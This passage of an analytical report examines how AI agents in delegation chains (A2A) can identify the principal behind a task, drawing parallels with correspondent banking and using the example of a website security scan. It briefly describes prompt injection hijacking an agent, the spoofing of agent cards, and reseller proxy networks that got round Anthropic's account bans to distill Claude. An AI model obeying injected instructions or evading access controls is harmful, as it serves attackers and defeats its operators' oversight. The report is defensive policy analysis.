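The protocol does not require either agent to reveal its plans, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client gets only a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. Companies can therefore cooperate without exposing their software to one another. But if the server passes part of the work to another agent, the client and that agent may never learn that the other is involved.

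### The fields in a request

Ghumare gives a sample request for a toll-free driving route to San Francisco airport. The message consists of an ID, the request text and the role "user". The role only distinguishes the client's messages from the server's, so it would be the same if the client were passing on a task for someone else. An access token sent with the message shows that the sender may use the service.

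Some other fields could hold information about the upstream principal, but none has that purpose:

- The context ID groups related tasks and messages.
- The "tenant" field helps the server to route a request. It has no defined format, so an outsider cannot read a customer's identity from it.
- The metadata can contain almost anything, including the principal's name, but the server cannot verify a name merely because the client has entered it.
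- An extension could add a field for the principal, but both companies would have to support it and agree on what counts as proof.

The A2A specification's list of core concepts does not include a record of who started a task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, also does not list one among its four main kinds of object, which are cards, messages, tasks and notification settings. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and technologies for identifying agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

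The identity information in the Agent Card describes the server. A client can use it to choose an agent, but the server receives no card from the client with a request.

The card is also only as reliable as the company that publishes it. The publisher can sign the card digitally, and anyone who checks the signature will notice if someone has since altered the card. This protects against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. Ghumare points out that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the signature. Otsuka and colleagues add that no third party confirms the card's claims, so a dishonest operator can sign a false card.

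### A website test that passes through three agents

Suppose a retailer wants to find security weaknesses in its online shop. An employee gives the job to the retailer's agent, which passes it to a security firm's agent. The security firm's agent does most of the work but passes an automated scan of the website to a scanning service's agent.

The scanning agent receives a request to scan the shop and list any weaknesses. If the shop's owner has agreed, this is an ordinary service. A thief planning to break in could send the same request.

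The table assumes that the security firm's agent logs in with a valid credential and adds a note that it is working for the retailer.

| What the scanning agent needs to know | Evidence it has | Can it verify this? |
|---|---|---|
| Which company sent the request | The security firm's credential | Yes, unless someone has stolen the credential |
| Whether the security firm is acting for someone else | The security firm's note | No |
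| Whether the retailer owns the website | Public information about the website | Often, but this does not show that the retailer ordered the scan |
| Whether the retailer agreed to the scan | The security firm's note | No |
| Whether the security firm changed the instructions | Only the version it received | No |
| How many agents handled the task earlier | Nothing in the standard fields | No |

The scanning service can reduce its risk with a contract that makes the security firm responsible for obtaining the owner's consent. The contract will help settle who pays if the scan turns out to be part of a burglary, but it does not help the agent recognise the thief beforehand.

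### Asking for approval further up the chain

The scanning agent can also ask before it starts. Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent pause a task, mark it as needing authorisation and explain what is missing. According to Ghumare, the security firm's agent can then answer, negotiate or refuse. That agent can also pause its own task and pass the question to the retailer's agent.

The retailer sees the question only if the security firm's agent forwards it, but the protocol offers a way to keep the security firm from reading the answer. Credentials should go straight to the agent that needs them, through a channel it controls, because every agent along the way could otherwise read them. The scanning service could send a link to its own web page and ask someone from the retailer to sign in there. It would still have to confirm that this person works for the retailer, since a dishonest security firm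 could forward the link to an accomplice.

The scanning agent must also recognise when there is something to ask about. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that current AI systems comply with any request that does not break a firm rule. In a long chain, each agent may then forward a harmful task without much thought. The three researchers want agents to stop when a request is technically permissible but its context is unclear, and to question the sender or ask a human to check. An agent that does this too often would lose much of its value, since people use agents partly to avoid such questions.

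### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Several proposals would instead attach proof of who the principal is to the request. Most build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give an app access to an online calendar without sharing a password. The app receives a token that specifies what it may do.

Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run agents on shared access keys. If five agents use one key, the service receiving a request cannot identify which of them sent it. An agent that reuses an employee's token creates a similar problem, because its actions look like the employee's own.

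Token exchange solves this for one hand-off. The retailer's agent presents its own credential and the employee's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token. The new token identifies the employee in its "sub" (subject) field and the agent in its "act" (actor) field, so a service that receives it can see who acted and for whom.

The scanning agent is two hand-offs further away. The security firm would need another token that preserved the earlier names, and the scanning service would have to trust the servers that issued both tokens. Companies that have never dealt with each other usually have no basis for such trust. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no protocol in use can prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action once a chain reaches its third or fourth step.

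South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more explicit record. It uses three tokens:

- A user's ID token comes from the service where the person logs in and identifies that person.
- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and can set out what the agent may do. It should also specify when the permission expires or how the user can revoke it.

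In the example, the employee's delegation token might permit the retailer's agent, until Friday, to arrange a test of the online shop. If the security firm's agent forwarded a copy, the scanning agent could check the signature and expiry date, which makes the token much better evidence than an unsigned note.

The token names the retailer's agent, so it does not prove that the retailer hired this security firm, which might have kept the copy from an earlier job that week. The employee's identity also does not prove that the employee is allowed to order tests of the website. South and colleagues allow that identity to be based on something as simple as an email account, which would be weak evidence of identity when the task is dangerous.

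A chain of tokens could also reveal more than the scanning agent needs. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, signed statements whose holder can disclose only some of the contents. The employee might prove, without giving his name, that the retailer has authorised him to order security tests. Someone would first have to issue him that credential, and the scanning service would have to trust the issuer.

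The extra tokens help only if someone requires them. South and colleagues note that simple tasks such as searching the web and writing code need no special authorisation. A public website responds to anyone who connects to it, so the scan would work without a token. For the tokens to matter, the scanning service would have to refuse jobs without one, and it might lose customers to a competitor that accepted those jobs.

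### Permissions that shrink at each step

Even a genuine principal can lose control of a task once other agents pass it on. The usual remedy is "scope attenuation", a rule that each agent may pass on only permissions it was given. If the retailer allows the security firm's agent to read the shop's source code but not its customer database, that agent cannot give the scanning agent access to the database.

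A computer can enforce this rule only if it can compare the permissions. Suppose the retailer grants "read-only testing" and the security firm passes on "standard assessment, level 2". The scanning service cannot determine which is narrower unless the companies have agreed on what the terms mean. Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for these comparisons.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, two researchers at Huawei, replace fixed lists of permissions with a map of relationships that changes as people grant and withdraw authority. An agent may use a resource only if it passes two tests:

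permitted agents = agents active in the right scope ∩ agents in a chain that starts with a permitted user

The symbol ∩ means that an agent must belong to both groups. The scope might be the retailer's testing project. For the second group, the system traces the chain from the scanning agent back through the other two agents to the employee, and checks whether the employee has access to the resource. This check deals with a weakness of the delegation token, because the employee cannot pass on access he does not have.

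The system repeats these tests each time an agent tries to act. If the employee's delegation expires on Friday evening, the chain breaks and all three agents lose access. An ordinary token's contents, by contrast, stay the same once the server issues it, even if circumstances change.

Ibrahim and Li also allow a limit, K, on how many times agents can pass a task on. In the example, the employee would set K for the retailer's agent.

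| Limit | Who may work on the test |
|---|---|
| K = 0 | Only the retailer's agent |
| K = 1 | The retailer's agent and the security firm's agent |
| K = 2 | All three agents |

A low limit makes it easier to find out who is responsible, but it can rule out a useful specialist. Enforcing the limit depends on the agents recording each hand-off. If the security firm's agent secretly gave the scan to the scanning service and presented the results as its own, the map would still show a chain of two agents.

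The main obstacle is that Ibrahim and Li assume a single, centralised trust domain that all the agents can reach. One large company could provide this for its own agents, but the retailer, the security firm and the scanning service would have to choose someone to run the map, trust that operator and let it see who hires whom. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial models, but these do not show whether separate companies would accept it.

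### Signed permission to pay

Payments give agents another reason to prove who authorised them. A2A does not handle payment authorisation itself. According to Ghumare, Google Cloud and PayPal are working on it alongside the protocol. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates in which a user records what an agent may buy, so a seller does not have to rely on the agent's own claim.

A signature is most useful if it covers the exact payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, ChainIT, designed to do this. Software combines details such as the payer, recipient, amount and currency into a short code, which a person approves. If an agent later changes the recipient or the amount, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. A separate record lists who gave the agent its authority, what it may spend and whether it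 may delegate to others. Blackburn and colleagues have a commercial interest in the system, and their paper describes the design without showing that it works at scale.

Signed approval of this kind would do little to identify the retailer to the scanning service. Suppose the retailer pays the security firm $5,000 for the whole test, and the security firm separately pays the scanning service $200 for its part. The scanning service can verify that the security firm approved the $200 payment, but the retailer never had to approve it.

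The scanning service would learn more from the mandate if the retailer paid the service directly. It would then have evidence that the retailer had agreed to buy a scan, but it would still need to check which website the retailer meant.

### Know Your Agent

Some companies now offer "Know Your Agent" checks, modeled on banks' customer checks. Vouched, for example, sells a service that verifies autonomous software. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) treats such checks as one part of a governance system that also includes records of what agents did, rules for involving a human and agreement on who is liable.

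The retailer might use a Know Your Agent check to find out who operates the security firm's agent and whether it has a good record. Otsuka and colleagues object that vetting one agent does not constrain the next agent in the chain. The security firm's agent may pass every test and then choose a careless scanning agent that the retailer has never examined.

The objection also applies in the other direction. If the scanning service vets the security firm's agent, it learns about its immediate client but not about the retailer or the thief who might be behind the job.

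A broader check could cover how an agent chooses the agents it delegates to and whether it verifies the people it works for. This would answer part of the objection, but it would be harder to carry out, because A2A lets an agent keep its methods private and the operator may have clients and suppliers it does not want to name.

Vetting of the agent itself is also hard to keep up to date. The operator can change the agent's instructions after the check, and the same AI model can behave differently in another context. Hundreds of copies can run at once with the same credential. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it is working for the attacker, but its credential remains valid.

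Otsuka and colleagues warn that stricter checks could also shut out hobbyists and small organisations that cannot afford formal credentials, however good their agents are. Employees whose useful but unregistered agents are blocked may run them through unofficial channels, where nobody keeps a record. They argue this from incentives and do not measure how often it happens.

### Checking how another agent checks

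Tomašev and colleagues accept that the first agent in a chain often cannot monitor the third. The two may have no contract, and the agent in the middle may keep its supplier secret from its client. Under their solution, the retailer's agent in the example would monitor how well the security firm's agent monitors the scanning agent.

The security firm's agent would check the scan and send the retailer's agent a short, signed report on the scan's quality and the computing time it used. The signature would prove who wrote the report but not that it was accurate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a trusted third party to certify the security firm's monitoring.

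This could make long chains manageable, since each agent would need to examine only its neighbour's work. It would also let the security firm protect its commercial secrets. But the certifier would have to be independent, and its findings could go out of date, as with an audit of a respondent bank's questionnaire. For some tasks, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs, which can show that an agent did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could confirm that a scan followed a set procedure, but not that the website's owner had agreed to it.

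The reports also go towards the retailer, so they help the principal supervise the work but don't help the scanning agent identify the principal. The security firm could likewise send the scanning service a signed statement of how it had confirmed the retailer's identity and consent, and a third party could certify that procedure. This would give the scanning service some reason to believe the statement, even if it never learned the retailer's name.

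### What companies can use now

Most of these remedies are still proposals. The table shows how far each had come by the most recent account of it in 2026.

| Mechanism | Stage | Main gap for the scanning agent |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Released, with software kits | No standard record of the upstream principal |
| OAuth 2.0 | Established standard | Works well for one hand-off, but not for a chain |
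| Tokens that name user and agent | Proposed by the OpenID Foundation for use with agents | No agreed way to extend them across several companies |
| Three-token delegation | Research proposal | Covers a user and an agent, not the agents that follow |
| Relationship map with a chain limit | Research prototype | Needs one system that all the companies trust |
| Certified monitoring reports | Conceptual proposal | Inform the principal, not the last agent |

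The more mature technology identifies software rather than principals. A standard called SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived credential after checking properties such as the machine account it uses. The payments company Block uses it in production with OAuth. The scanning service could use such a credential to confirm that a request came from the security firm's genuine program, but could not learn from it why the program had sent the request.

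The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received a draft called AIMS. The draft would tie an agent's credential to the person or organisation that owns it and require a record of each delegation. When Otsuka and colleagues published their survey in April 2026, AIMS was still an individual submission, not an agreed standard, and its section on security considerations read "TODO Security".

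The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on AI agent identity. It covers how agents prove their identity, what they may do, how to stop them or their operators from later denying an action, how to control prompt injection, and governance. The paper does not explain how to build any of this. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' systems work together.

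In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gave organisations more specific guidance, which calls for a registry of trusted agents and short-lived credentials, and bars agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. According to a companion paper, the design of identity and delegation systems for agents remains unresolved.

No standard ensures that one company's logs will match another's, so until companies adopt a common format, investigators will have to reconstruct a chain from separate records. The retailer and the security firm use one task ID for the website test, and the scanning service uses another for its part. The security firm may be the only company that can connect the two. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 24.4 per cent of organisations reported full visibility into communication between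 their agents.

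## How far the banking record applies to agents

Several writers want companies to check AI agents much as banks check their customers. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, proposes that banks establish who owns an agent, assess its risks and keep monitoring it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites American rules on identifying bank customers to support a public registry that would trace agents to their owners. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already applied the idea to companies that sell computing power for advanced AI.

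These proposals concern a direct customer or the agent itself. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing a nested relationship. In its model, a client instructs a wealth manager, who instructs AI agents, but the paper draws on economic theory rather than correspondent banking. No published work seems to have compared delegation chains with nested banking, so the parallels below are inferences from the banking record, except where a named source deals with agents directly.

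### An intermediary with something to hide

In the website test, the security firm knows whether the retailer agreed to a scan. The firm would lose a fee if it admitted that the retailer had not agreed, and a break-in would mainly hurt the retailer. The regional bank in the payment example had much the same reasons not to ask about the importing firm. The banking record is a fair guide to any chain of agents in which these conditions hold.

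The patterns in the banking record also hold among payment companies, some of which resemble agent operators more than banks do. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Nesting* describes payment firms that specialise in dubious merchants that larger institutions would reject. Such a firm may reach a bank through another payment company, and every firm in the chain may claim to have checked the merchant.

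Information can also be lost without dishonesty. Kurz and colleagues simulated wealth management decisions in eight situations. When the manager's instructions left out what the client owed, the AI broke the liquidity limits twice. When they gave the wrong weight to the client's interests, it made a different choice in four cases. The AI followed its instructions each time. Because the cases were invented, they show how an omission can cause a wrong decision further down the chain, but not how often this happens. A scanning service that checks only for dishonesty would miss such errors.

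The comparison with banking fails for some chains of agents. If one company runs all three agents, it has little reason to hide the principal's identity from any of them. A security firm that has agreed to pay for any unauthorised scan also has good reason to ask for consent, if it has the money to pay.

### Five banking measures and their counterparts

| Banking measure | Counterpart for agents | Failure to expect | Condition on which it worked |
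|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting the respondent | Checks on the company that sends the task | The company passes, but its own clients stay unknown (Hanover Bank) | The respondent feared losing its account, and the correspondent could tell good controls from bad |
| Attestation | A signed statement that the principal has consented | False answers that look complete (Danske's Estonian branch) | The correspondent had evidence of its own to compare with the answers |
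| Information that travels | A token that names the principal | An intermediary removes the name or presents the task as its own (Lloyds) | The first bank had verified the name, and every later bank passed it on |
| Monitoring | A search for patterns across many requests | Too many alerts, or alerts that lead to no action (Wachovia, Deutsche Bank) | Staff had time to investigate and were willing to close the account |
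| Exclusion | A ban on an account, an agent or a company | The excluded party returns through someone else | A few banks controlled access to dollars, and a respondent could not easily replace it |

Vetting is likely to work better on companies than on individual agents. A correspondent can visit a respondent's office, but *How to Count AIs* points out that an agent has no phone number to call and no manager to meet. Agents may also be short-lived. In *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), GLEIF expects them to work in groups on many small tasks, with credentials that their operators issue and revoke "on the fly". GLEIF is the foundation behind the Legal Entity Identifier, the company code that CPMI promoted to banks. It has an interest here because it wants to extend that code to agents, but its point about lifespans holds regardless. An agent that exists for an hour would be gone before an outside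 body could vet it, but the company that launched it would still be there.

An agent's signature may deter false statements less than a signature does in banking. Two named officers sign a respondent bank's questionnaire and might have to explain it to a prosecutor, whereas an agent can sign thousands of statements an hour without anyone reading them. The agent's signature is then useful only if it can be traced to a company that can be held liable for a false statement. Even then, enforcement can be slow. Danske did not plead guilty until fourteen years after its branch first misled an American bank.

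Agents have a technical advantage over banks when information about the original client has to travel with a request. Nobody in New York could see that Lloyds had edited a payment message, but a digital signature would reveal a change to a token. The signature would not help if the security firm discarded the token and ordered the scan in its own name. To prevent that, the scanning service would have to refuse tasks without a token, or at least ask every client whether it was acting for someone else.

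A rule for agents would also have to define where a chain starts. FATF did not settle this for payments until 2025, when it defined the start of the chain as the institution that takes the originator's instruction. The equivalent for agents would be the company that first accepts a task from a person, and that company would have to record the person's identity.

Orders that combine several clients' requests cause a further difficulty. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that when institutions settle many payments with one net amount, FATF requires each payment's details to accompany the underlying payment but not the net settlement. A security firm might similarly order one scan of ten clients' websites. The scanning service would need the ten names, or at least a way to obtain them, because each website's owner has to consent separately.

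Monitoring software will have to learn what is normal for an agent. A customer might tell an agent to move anything above $2,000 into savings every day, and Gorelov warns that such constant automatic transfers can confuse systems built around human habits. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests giving fraud detection software the user's original instruction and the agent's identity token. This could reduce false alerts, but the instruction would have to come from a reliable source. If the intermediary supplies it, the software again relies on the party it is meant to check.

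### How resellers gave outsiders access to Claude

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories obtained access anyway, through commercial proxy services that resell Claude and other models. The laboratories used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

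A proxy service resembles a respondent bank that sells access to others. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The company still identified some of the principals without the resellers' help. It matched internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and found accounts that shared payment methods or sent synchronized traffic. It says it traced one laboratory's accounts to specific researchers. Tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same ability, looked suspicious even though a single request might look harmless. Correspondents could similarly have searched Danske's payments for shared addresses.

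A later case looks even more like nesting. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. The customers thought that Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. Neither end of the chain knew about the other, whereas the importing firm knows that its dollars go through other banks.

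Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports about 300,000 forwarded requests in ten days through Moonshot's 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, a normal rate for an ordinary user. The article attributes more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba through some 3,500 accounts, or roughly 43,000 per account. Alibaba's accounts also shared one fixed instruction, which helped Anthropic connect them. Volume alone would probably have exposed Alibaba's accounts but not Moonshot's.

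These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors, and it also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Exame reports that the FBI and two other American agencies had made a broader accusation two days earlier, naming six Chinese companies. Even if every allegation is correct, the cases Anthropic found cannot show how many resellers it missed.

### No licence to withdraw

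A bank needs a licence, a supervisor and usually years of work before it can send its first dollar payment. It therefore has a lot to lose, and regulators know where to find it. The operator of a banned agent can often start again under a new name the next morning, which ABLV could not do.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, notes that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. The security firm in the example may be a registered company, but registration does not mean anyone has examined how it checks its clients. The American banks of the 1990s trusted foreign licences too readily, whereas a scanning service has no licence at all.

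The dollar system also has a few banks that most payments must pass through, and these banks can set terms for everyone else. No single group has this power over agents, but two come close. Companies that provide the most capable models can refuse customers, though Anthropic describes mixed results from this. Card networks can set conditions for agents that make payments. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed payments by agents since December 2025, and Blackburn and colleagues note that Visa has a protocol for proving an agent's identity to merchants. But no card network is involved in the scan if the scanning service sends a monthly invoice.

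An agent that one system refuses may also find another that doesn't require identification. Gong contrasts banks, which must identify a counterparty and open an account for it, with decentralised finance, where software can use financial services on a blockchain without either step. He claims only that this already works, not that it is safer. Exclusion was the strongest banking measure, and it will probably lose the most effectiveness when applied to agents.

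### A task is easier to question than a payment

In other respects the last agent is better placed than the correspondent. The New York bank receives a sum of money, some names and perhaps a reference to machine parts. The scanning agent receives the website's address and a description of what to do there. It can see that the target is a shop and that an unauthorised scan could help a thief.

The scanning agent can also ask questions before it acts, whereas a correspondent bank usually questions a payment only after it has gone through. The agent can wait for an answer and refuse the task if none comes, and nothing happens to the shop in the meantime.

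A payment can pass an AI system's assessment but lose its authorisation before the bank commits it. Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, propose that the bank recheck the authorisation, the spending limit and its own ability to recover losses when it commits the payment. They tested this on invented sequences of events. The renewed check blocked the payment in 123 of them, including 23 in which a system that relied on the earlier assessment would have let it through.

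The scanning service could do the same and confirm the retailer's permission when the scan starts, rather than when the task arrives. But the three researchers assume that one institution holds an up-to-date record and that every payment must pass its check. With three companies in the chain, news that the retailer had withdrawn its permission might reach the security firm on Monday and the scanning service on Thursday.

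Someone with a harmful aim can also split the work into tasks that each look harmless, so reading a task helps most when that task is dangerous on its own.

### Who answers for a sub-agent?

Suppose the scan goes ahead without the shop owner's consent and a burglar uses the results. The legal questions are whether an AI agent may delegate to other agents and who should be liable when harm occurs. Kolt (2025) raises both in *Governing AI Agents* and approaches them through the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

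Under the definition Kolt cites, an agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. This definition fits the companies in the chain better than their software, because a program can't consent in the legal sense. It also fits companies that deal directly with each other better than those further apart in the chain. The retailer agreed to let the security firm act for it, but may never have heard of the scanning service.

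Under the common law, a human agent who appoints a subagent is normally responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. By analogy, the security firm would be responsible to the retailer if a careless scan crashed the shop. This rule is of little use to a shop owner who never hired anyone. The thief is responsible but may be impossible to find, the security firm may be a front, and the scanning service may be the only party with any money, a position similar to that of correspondent banks in New York.

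GLEIF believes that existing law can already allocate responsibility, and that companies mainly lack practical ways to prove who authorised what. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and enforcement, will work on agents that act at great speed and whose decisions nobody can interpret, and he calls for new legal and technical infrastructure. Some of the disagreement is about emphasis, since both want better records of who stands behind an agent.

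Who is responsible for an agent may also depend on the industry. *SoK* discusses a model for crypto-assets in which the platform operator, rather than each agent, would have to identify customers and prevent money laundering. Gorelov expects liability for an agent's errors could shift from banks to the AI company. Freshfields finds no guidance yet on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit.

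The Bancrédito penalty suggests a workable standard for the scanning service. A court could hold the service liable if it ignored a warning it already had, such as complaints of unauthorised scans from the security firm's last three "clients". Liability for every harmful scan, however careful the service had been, would compensate more victims but also give the service a strong reason to turn strangers away.

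### When services refuse every unknown agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. It compares unregistered agents to staff whose identity nobody has checked, and argues that a company which would turn such people away should turn the software away too.

The cost of this policy would fall unevenly. Suppose the scanning service charges $200 for a scan that costs $140 to run, and confirming that a stranger has the website owner's consent takes $80 of staff time. The service loses $20 on a small shop's single order. A large client that orders a hundred scans of its own websites needs only one check and yields almost $6,000 in profit. The service could turn away every unknown agent without suspecting any of them, just as correspondents dropped small, honest banks.

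The small shop would then probably send its order through a company whose agent is registered. The scanning service would see the company's familiar name and have less information about the shop than before.

Model access has already followed a similar course. Anthropic excludes a whole country for what it calls national security reasons, yet ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* reports that Claude remains widely available there. Ordinary developers who use resellers take on new risks. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* warns that a reseller can read every request it forwards, might leak or sell the contents, and may secretly supply a cheaper model than advertised. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the first risk is clear regardless, because the reseller receives the requests as readable text.

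A service still doesn't have to accept everyone, and it can close an account when it has evidence against the owner. A cheaper check would help, since the service in the example could profitably accept the small shop if confirming consent cost less than $60.

### Why a service might insist on a name

A thief's request for a scan can be identical to the shop owner's, so the scanning service may be unable to tell them apart however carefully it reads them. The harm depends entirely on who is asking, which the service cannot learn under a rule that leaves the principal anonymous.

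Banking offers some direct support for this argument, since American filters stopped Credit Suisse's payments for sanctioned customers only when the payment messages included the customers' names.

A verified name would also make a ban last longer. Anthropic could close thousands of accounts, but the people behind them could open more because nothing reliably connected a new account to the owner of a closed one. If the service knew who the principal was, it could refuse that person or company no matter which intermediary sent the task.

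Customers could benefit from registration as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that without it, an organisation can't tell whether a customer authorised an agent, what the agent may do, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up. A registered agent would give the customer a verifiable record of everything it had done in their name, which would be useful to a retailer accused of ordering a scan it knew nothing about.

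### Why naming everyone could do more harm

A request to an agent can reveal much more than a payment does, such as someone's illness, a dispute with an employer or an unannounced product. Exame reports that the exchanges Anthropic examined included sensitive information from individuals and large multinational companies. If every request carried a verified name, each company in the chain could build a file on who had asked for what.

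Anonymity also has lawful uses. *Private Again* (2026) argues that agents could restore the privacy buyers have lost online, because an agent can conceal the whole transaction and not just the payment or the message. A seller that doesn't know who is buying can't easily treat some buyers worse than others. The drawback, given in the paper's subtitle, is that discrimination would become harder to prove. Requiring the agent itself to be identified would defeat the arrangement, in the paper's view, but exempting agents altogether would make them a tool for laundering money.

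A general requirement might also fail to catch the right people. A fraudster can put a front company's name in a token as easily as in a payment message, and the proxy networks already ran thousands of accounts on false details. The criminals with the most to gain would invest in better false identities, and honest users would still give up their privacy and pay for the checks.

This objection is convincing for most tasks. A service that translates a menu or looks up a train doesn't need to know who wants the answer. The objection is much weaker for the website scan, where a mistake could help a thief, but even there the service needs the owner's consent more than the owner's name. The service could ask the client to have a short code placed on the website and then check for it. Only someone with control of the site could place the code, and the security firm could not fake it by altering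 a message. The New York correspondent had no comparable way to test whether the importing firm's money was clean.

The code would not stop a thief who had already taken over the website. Many other tasks can't be checked this way, because their safety depends on who will use the result and for what. When such a task is dangerous, the service has to know the principal, trust an intermediary that does, or decline the work.
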